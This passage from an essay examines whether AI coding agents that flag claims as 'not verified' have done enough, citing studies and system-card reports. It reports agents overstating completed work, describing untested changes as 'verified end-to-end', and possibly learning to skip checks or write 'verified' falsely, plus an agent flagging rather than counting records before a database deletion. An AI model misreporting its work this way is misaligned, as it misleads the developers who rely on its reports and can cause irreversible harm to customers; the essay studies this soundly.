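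When the stakes are high, even a small chance of error justifies a check. If somebody is about to delete a database and would lose 3,000 minutes to an error, a 2-minute check by the reader saves time on average even when the chance of error is one in 1,200. The agent should therefore flag any unchecked claim that someone will use to justify a step they can't undo, even if it has no reason to doubt the claim.

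### What agents report now

Recent studies mostly describe agents that make unchecked claims without flagging them. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents later admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported that its changes to a database were complete after its tests passed, but its code skipped a step for tables that already had a certain kind of key. The error closely resembles the one in the billing script, which failed only for customers without an address.

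Anthropic has reported similar problems in its own models. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes the system card (a document about a model's tests and risks) that the company published for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic screened 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5 and found 41 instances of unverified guesses stated as fact and 16 of work wrongly described as done or verified. In one session, the model changed a revenue report, did several checks without running the program, and called the result "verified end-to-end." The user ran it at once and got an error, so the check the model had skipped was evidently easy.

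Saying "I have not verified this" is an improvement on that. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build other agents, all nine unsupported final reports claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. With only 21 reports, the true error rate could be as high as about 13%, but an admission seems much more trustworthy than a claim of success.

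This is a reason to be careful about discouraging flags. If developers penalize an agent for every "not verified", it may learn to write "verified" instead, replacing a true statement with a false one. That could undo progress companies have made on honesty. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports from the same system card that the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 65.2% for Anthropic's earlier Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5.

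An agent can be honest about what it hasn't checked and still skip checks it could have run. According to a blog post by the training company Data Science Dojo, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 wrote itself a reference document in which it flagged its uncertainty, but verified only 7% to 33% of its answers. Fable 5 verified up to 73% and turned what it learned into rules for later tasks. The comparison suggests that Opus 4.7 flagged some answers it could have checked, though the post doesn't say how much effort each check would have taken, and the figure for Fable 5 comes from its strongest runs. Nobody seems to have counted how often agents in ordinary use write "not verified" when an easy test was available. Researchers could do this with the kind of records Yang and colleagues used, by listing the flagged claims and trying to run the missing tests.

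### Whether disclosure makes the discloser less careful

A flag might also change the behavior of whoever writes it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers who stood to gain if the people they advised erred in a particular direction. Advisers who disclosed this conflict of interest could give more biased advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough, even though disclosure is supposed to protect them by making them skeptical.

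The researchers propose two reasons why advisers may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may feel morally licensed to exaggerate because the listener has been warned, or they may do it strategically, to make up for how much they expect the listener to discount their advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

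Later studies differ on how common this is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments conflict and that some suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy tested advisers who had reputations to protect and a reason to talk up one of the jars of coins they described to clients. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse but may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

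These results apply to AI agents only loosely. The advisers disclosed a motive to mislead, whereas the agent disclosed a missing test. There is also little reason to think that a language model feels licensed by a confession, as a person might. But training could produce a similar result. If human or automated graders give an honest flag as much credit as a completed test, and the test takes longer, the agent may learn to flag the claim and skip the test.

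The effect on companies may be more direct, because people run them. A manager who believes that a notice protects both the user and the company has less reason to pay for automatic tests. Competition might correct this if customers could see which agents left fewer errors, as it seems to do for advisers with reputations. But a missing customer record can go unnoticed for months.

Researchers could easily measure whether flagging claims as unchecked makes agents check less. They could give one agent the same tasks twice, once with an instruction to mark anything it hadn't verified and once without, and count the tests it ran each time. If it ran fewer with the instruction, developers would have to require tests separately.

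### When a flag is enough

A flag can replace a check if the agent can't reasonably run the check itself. The check may need access that the agent lacks, or take more effort than preventing the error is worth. The developer may also have agreed to do the testing, for instance by asking for a quick draft. In that case, the agreement relieves the agent of the job, and the flag only reminds the developer of what they agreed to. Such an agreement is a much better reason to skip the check when the risks fall on the developer than when they fall on customers.

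The flag also has to give the reader a real chance to prevent the harm. The agent should state what it left unchecked and what could go wrong, and tell whoever makes the decision before they decide. Flags should be rare enough that this person is still likely to notice this one. If the agent filled its earlier reports with needless flags, the person is more likely to miss it, and the agent may need to ask a direct question or block the next step.

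The twentieth report doesn't meet these conditions. The agent had just copied records from one database to another, so it had access to both and could have counted the records in each within seconds. The totals would have differed. Nobody had asked it to skip this check. Its flag looked the same as the nineteen earlier ones, and in it the agent named no particular risk and didn't mention keeping the old database until someone had compared the two. The agent was honest about what it hadn't done, but it didn't take reasonable care.

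An agent can meet its duty to check a claim and still be wrong. Suppose the script had copied every customer, so the totals matched, but had garbled a few foreign addresses. An agent that had counted the records and run the existing tests might have taken reasonable steps and still missed the error.

The answer would also be different if the company had barred the agent from its live data and a developer had run the script. The agent could not have counted the records, so a flag would have been the best it could do. It could have written, "I can't see the live database. Compare the number of customers in the old and new versions before you delete anything." If the previous nineteen reports had ended with test results instead of the same disclaimer, the developer would probably have read this flag.
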